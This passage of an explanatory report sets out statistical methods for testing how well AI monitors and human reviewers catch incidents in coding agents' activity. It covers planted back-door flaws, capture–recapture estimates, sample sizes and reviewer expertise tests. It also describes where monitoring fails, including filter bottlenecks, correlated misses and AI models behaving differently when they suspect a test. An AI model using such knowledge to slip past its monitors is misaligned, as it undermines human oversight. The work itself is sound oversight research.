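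Reports from users and staff can also reveal incidents that automated monitors miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites an analysis by Yan and others, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in cloud services for generative AI. By contrast, OpenAI found that the monitor for its coding agents had flagged everything that employees reported. Neither finding covers incidents that nobody reported, but a company that keeps such reports gets some examples of misses at no extra cost.

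### Seeded incidents

Seeded incidents avoid much of the labelling problem because the company knows the true answer in advance. Pistillo and colleagues want developers to report such a test to governments. Their proposed measure of *end-to-end detection* is the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The flaws should span all of the agents' activity, including any that the monitors don't cover.

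Pistillo and colleagues want the measure to focus on the human reviewers, who are the last defence when a monitor fails. Apollo Research has already planted failures in real agent transcripts to test two monitoring tools, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues say nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what monitors flag.

Other industries in the United States already do this. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose contents only the regulator knows, and face sanctions if they fail.

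A company learns most if it records the stage at which each seeded incident was lost. In the earlier example, where people confirmed only 52% of incidents, the largest losses came from the filter and the reviewers, so buying a better monitor would be the wrong remedy.

At Anthropic, people see only about 50 of 100,000 weekly flags, so hardly any seeded incidents would reach reviewers unless the filter ranked them highly. An end-to-end test would therefore mostly measure the filter. To test the reviewers as well, the company has to put some seeded incidents directly into their queue. If five of the 50 weekly cases were seeded, they would take a tenth of the reviewers' time and total about 250 after a year, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points either way.

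Tests with seeded incidents will probably overstate how well the programme detects real ones. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Seeded incidents also cover only the misconduct their writers have thought of. Modified versions of real incidents may be more convincing than invented ones. Incidents that random audits find are especially useful because the monitor has already missed them.

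### Estimating what everyone missed

If people and the monitor search the same transcripts independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose the monitor finds 60 incidents, people find 20, and 15 of these are the same. The monitor caught 15 of the 20 that people found, or 75%. If it catches 75% of all incidents, its 60 imply a total of 80:

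estimated total = (found by monitor × found by people) / found by both = (60 × 20) / 15 = 80.

Together they found 65 different incidents, so an estimated 15 escaped both.

Ecologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to count animals. It requires a record of which incidents each party found, not just how many. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops methods for inspections of goods where the overlap between inspectors' findings was not recorded. According to the paper, estimates should be more precise when the overlap is recorded.

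An estimate based on 20 human findings is imprecise. A true sensitivity from about 53% to 89% could easily produce 15 matches out of 20, so the total could be from about 68 to 113.

The formula divides by zero when there is no overlap. Chapman's correction avoids this by adding one to each number and subtracting one from the result, which gives 79 instead of 80 here. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to a case where one review found 12 defects and another found none. The estimated total is 12, which implies that nothing was missed, but a review that found nothing can't support that conclusion.

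More seriously, the searches are often not independent. If people read only flagged transcripts, the monitor has already found everything they find, and the estimated total always equals the monitor's count. The company therefore needs people who search without seeing the flags.

Even then, people and the monitor may both overlook the same subtle incidents. In the earlier example with 200 incidents, the monitor flagged 140, and employees reported 20 conspicuous ones, all of which the monitor had also flagged. The overlap formula estimates a total of 140, although 60 more incidents went unnoticed.

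Moderately correlated misses are enough to make the estimate much too low. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested programs that detect AI-written text, and on one collection of such texts, the misses of two detectors had a correlation of 0.27. If the misses of the monitor and the people in the example had the same correlation, findings of 60, 20 and 15 would mean there were about 143 incidents in total, and both would have missed 78 of them rather than 15. People and a monitor may be less alike than two programs, but a company can't measure their correlation without already knowing about the incidents both missed.

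Two detectors from the same developer were more likely to miss the same texts. The newer one missed 36% of the texts the older one missed, but only 4% of those it caught. A company that uses a second monitor to look for the first one's misses should therefore buy it from a different developer. It should also treat any estimate of total incidents based on the overlap between two searches as a minimum, unless it has reason to think the searches tend to find different incidents.

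### How many incidents the test needs

Suppose the monitor catches 85% of incidents and the combination catches 90%. The combination gains 9% of incidents that the monitor would have missed, but loses 4% that the monitor had caught and a reviewer dismissed. Since both arms judge the same cases, the company can use a paired test, which counts only the cases where the two arms differ. If g is the share gained and l the share lost, the number of true incidents needed is

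n = [1.96√(g + l) + 0.84√(g + l − (g − l)²)]² / (g − l)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With g = 0.09 and l = 0.04, the company needs about 406 incidents, in which it would expect about 37 gains and 16 losses. If the two arms were equally good, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

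| Monitor's sensitivity | Combination's sensitivity | Gained | Lost | True incidents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 5% | 0% | 155 |
| 85% | 90% | 9% | 4% | 406 |
| 85% | 90% | 12% | 7% | 595 |
| 85% | 87% | 5% | 3% | 1,568 |

The more often reviewers change the monitor's verdicts for the worse, the more incidents the company needs to show the same net gain. Detecting a small gain requires a very large test. If the company gave the two arms different incidents instead of the same ones, it would need about 686 per arm to detect the five-point difference.

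Complementarity also requires the combination to beat the reviewers alone. This adds little difficulty if the reviewers are far worse than the monitor. If they are about as good, the chance of passing both comparisons with 406 incidents is between 60% and 80%.

If one transcript in 10,000 contains an incident, collecting 406 incidents would take about four million transcripts, and somebody would have to find every incident in them. Most companies will therefore have to rely heavily on seeded incidents, which must differ from each other in more than their details. If a company makes 400 incidents by changing the details of 20 scripts, and outcomes within a script have a correlation of 0.2, the test is about as informative as one with 83 unrelated incidents.

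The same caution applies to reviewers. If two reviewers judge all 406 incidents, the result shows only how well those two work with the monitor, and a third might do much worse.

### Whether experts know something the model doesn't

Before paying for a test of this size, the company can check whether its reviewers have anything to add. Their accuracy won't settle this, because a reviewer may be worse than the monitor overall and still know things that it doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, offer a test called ExpertTest that looks for such knowledge directly. If the expert has nothing to add, then among cases that look the same to the model, her verdicts should have no relation to the truth. The procedure is:

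1. Put the cases into pairs that are identical, or as similar as possible, in the information available to the model.
2. Calculate the expert's error over all the pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin and, if it lands heads, swap the expert's two verdicts. Then recalculate her error.
4. Repeat the third step many times, say 1,000.
5. Count how often the swapped verdicts have a lower error than the real ones, breaking ties at random. That share is approximately the p-value.

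If random swapping almost always makes the expert look worse, she must have been able to tell apart cases that the model couldn't.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient, such as blood pressure and pulse. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60% of patients, while the doctors' decisions were right for 55%. Both methods identified nearly everyone who turned out to need hospital care, but the doctors admitted more people unnecessarily.

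The researchers then compared 1,000 pairs of patients with the same values for all nine facts. In most pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions did not change their accuracy, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. Of the 44 swaps that did change it, 42 would have made the doctors less accurate and only 2 more accurate. The doctors clearly knew something that the score did not include. For example, they could ask whether a patient was taking blood thinners.

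Two transcripts are almost never identical, so a company can't copy this exactly. Alur and colleagues suggest pairing cases that received the same prediction from a particular model, which suits incident monitoring better. Suppose a company finds 60 pairs with equal monitor scores, in which one transcript is an incident and the other isn't, and the reviewer flagged just one. If she flagged the incident in 40 pairs, luck is an unlikely explanation, since guessing would do that well less than 1% of the time.

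This version of the test supports a weaker conclusion, because the doctors knew something that no model limited to the same nine facts could have used, whereas the reviewer may only have read the transcript more carefully than this monitor did. The next version of the monitor might match her. To find out, the company could repeat the test with reviewers who see only the transcript. If they fail and reviewers with access to logs and engineers pass, the reviewers' advantage probably comes from information outside the transcript and should last longer.

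The test also needs true answers from an independent source. It assumes that the expert's decision doesn't change the outcome, which is false when, for example, a reviewer stops an agent before it does any harm. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to interventions, in a study of college advisers who decide which students to help. Passing the test shows only that useful knowledge exists, so the company still has to find a way of working that uses it.

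### How much that knowledge is worth

A method by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, puts a value on what each party adds. It compares the best results that anyone could achieve with and without the extra information:

value added by reviewers = R(monitor's output and reviewers' verdicts) − R(monitor's output),

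where R is the average payoff from making the best possible use of the information, given the prices set for misses and false alarms. To estimate it, the company fits one model that predicts incidents from the monitor's output alone and another that also uses the reviewers' verdicts. It chooses the cheaper action for each case under each model, then compares the average costs, preferably on cases that neither model was fitted to.

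At the invented company A described earlier, the best rule that used both the reviewer's and the monitor's ratings did five percentage points better than the monitor alone. Following whichever of the two was more confident did worse than the monitor alone, so a company using that rule would be making poor use of helpful reviewers.

Guo and colleagues found a similar gap when they analysed data on people trying to spot deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total value of the available information, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements still contained only about 30%, which means they didn't use much of the information in those predictions.

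The measure can help a company choose what to fix. If the reviewers' verdicts add value but the reviewers and monitor together don't perform better than the monitor alone, the problem is how the two work together. If the verdicts add nothing, a new interface won't help, and the reviewers need either information that the monitor lacks or a different job.

Testing for complementarity can also help in choosing a monitor. Amin and colleagues point out that an AI may become more accurate only by getting better at what the person already knows, which adds little to the pair. Guo and colleagues tested this with 421 people who estimated house prices. They built two AI models of nearly equal accuracy, but only one used two facts that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. That model reduced people's percentage error by 6.2 points, compared with 6.0 for the other. With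 an explanation that highlighted where the AI had extra information, the figures were 6.9 and 5.3. The difference without the explanation is tiny, and the researchers created the extra information on purpose, so this is only a demonstration. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends this idea by training a language model to point out useful signals in a text that the decision-maker hasn't used.

### Testing again as data accumulate

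A company that keeps collecting labelled incidents should always test the monitor on incidents that happened after the ones used to tune it. For example, it can tune the monitor on incidents up to June and test it on those from July to September. If it mixed the months at random, the monitor could look good at detecting earlier incidents because it had learned from later ones, which would not be available in practice.

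After each round, the company can plot the sensitivity of all three arms, at the same false-positive rate, against the number of labelled incidents collected so far. The lines should have error bars, because early crossings are based on few test incidents and may be due to chance. The plot should also mark every change of monitor or agent, since a sudden jump at one of those points probably isn't due to the extra labels.

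Any such change calls for a new test. Running the old monitor on the new transcripts as well takes little effort and prevents the common mistake of comparing monitors on different sets of incidents. Suppose the old monitor caught 90% of last year's incidents but catches only 80% of this year's, while the new one catches 88% of this year's. The agents' behaviour has become harder to detect, and the new monitor has recovered most of the loss. Without the 80% figure, the new monitor would look slightly worse than the old one.

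Reviewers improve with practice and may lose skills they no longer use, so the company can't recreate their earlier state and has to measure their unaided performance again for each test. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that decides how much human practice to pay for. With the best automated checker in the model, people and checker together detect 99.3% of errors, so the organisation stops paying for practice. When that checker first fails, people alone detect only 21.5%. With a less informative checker, the organisation detects 86.8% of errors in normal times, but its people keep their skills and detect 75.0% when the checker first fails.

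These figures come from a model with chosen values, not from a real workplace, and in the model most of the gap closes within ten periods as people retrain. But the example shows why a test with the monitor switched on can't reveal whether reviewers could manage without it. Gan and Gan also found that people can quickly recover part of the loss by accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% during the failure, which lets them detect 50.6% of errors without any extra skill.

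Some regulators require people to stay in practice. In the United States, nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A company could likewise use the reviewers-alone arm of its test to keep reviewers in practice as well as to measure their performance.

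Repeated testing makes false discoveries more likely. If the combination is no better than the monitor, a company that checks its growing data five times at the 5% level has about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference at some point. If it tests twelve separate monitor versions, the chance is 46%. The company should fix the number of checks in advance and use a stricter level for each. The simplest method divides 5% by the number of checks, so five checks would each use 1%. In the main example, this raises the number of incidents needed at any one check from 406 to about 605. Less strict corrections exist, but they also increase the number of incidents needed.

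### The objection that the result is already out of date

A company can only measure complementarity on past transcripts, which Ferrario and colleagues raise as a general problem with the concept. Measuring it requires the true answers, so nobody can tell whether the reviewer and the monitor complement each other on today's transcript. If the true answer were available, the company wouldn't need the monitor's. The definition also doesn't specify how long a result should hold as the data, the machine or the people change.

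They reply that past complementarity is evidence about a process, meaning a particular way of combining human and machine judgement on a given task. If the process has a good record, a manager or regulator who can't check today's verdict still has some reason to accept it. The evidence is stronger if the gain from combining them was large, lasted through updates and didn't overburden the reviewers. It also needs support from other evidence, such as evidence of proper training and a procedure for handling updates.

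This is a reasonable answer, because the same objection applies to every measure of accuracy, including the monitor's own sensitivity, and nobody proposes to stop measuring that. But complementarity is more fragile than most such measures because it depends on a comparison. Suppose the monitor alone catches 85% of incidents and the pair catches 90%. If an update raises the monitor to 91% while the pair stays at 90%, complementarity disappears even though no arm of the test has got worse, and a manager who tracks only the pair's score will miss the change.

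Past results are also least useful for new kinds of misconduct, which may be where a company most hopes people will help. Forward testing can show how the human-machine pair handled incidents that were new at the time, but there will be few of those.

A published result should therefore state the monitor's version, who the reviewers were, what they could see, the dates of the transcripts and the weights given to misses and false alarms. It should expire when any of these changes substantially. Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, because companies would then optimise for a yes-or-no comparison instead of reliability. A company could satisfy such a rule without catching any more incidents, by choosing a bad cut-off for the monitor it uses as the baseline.
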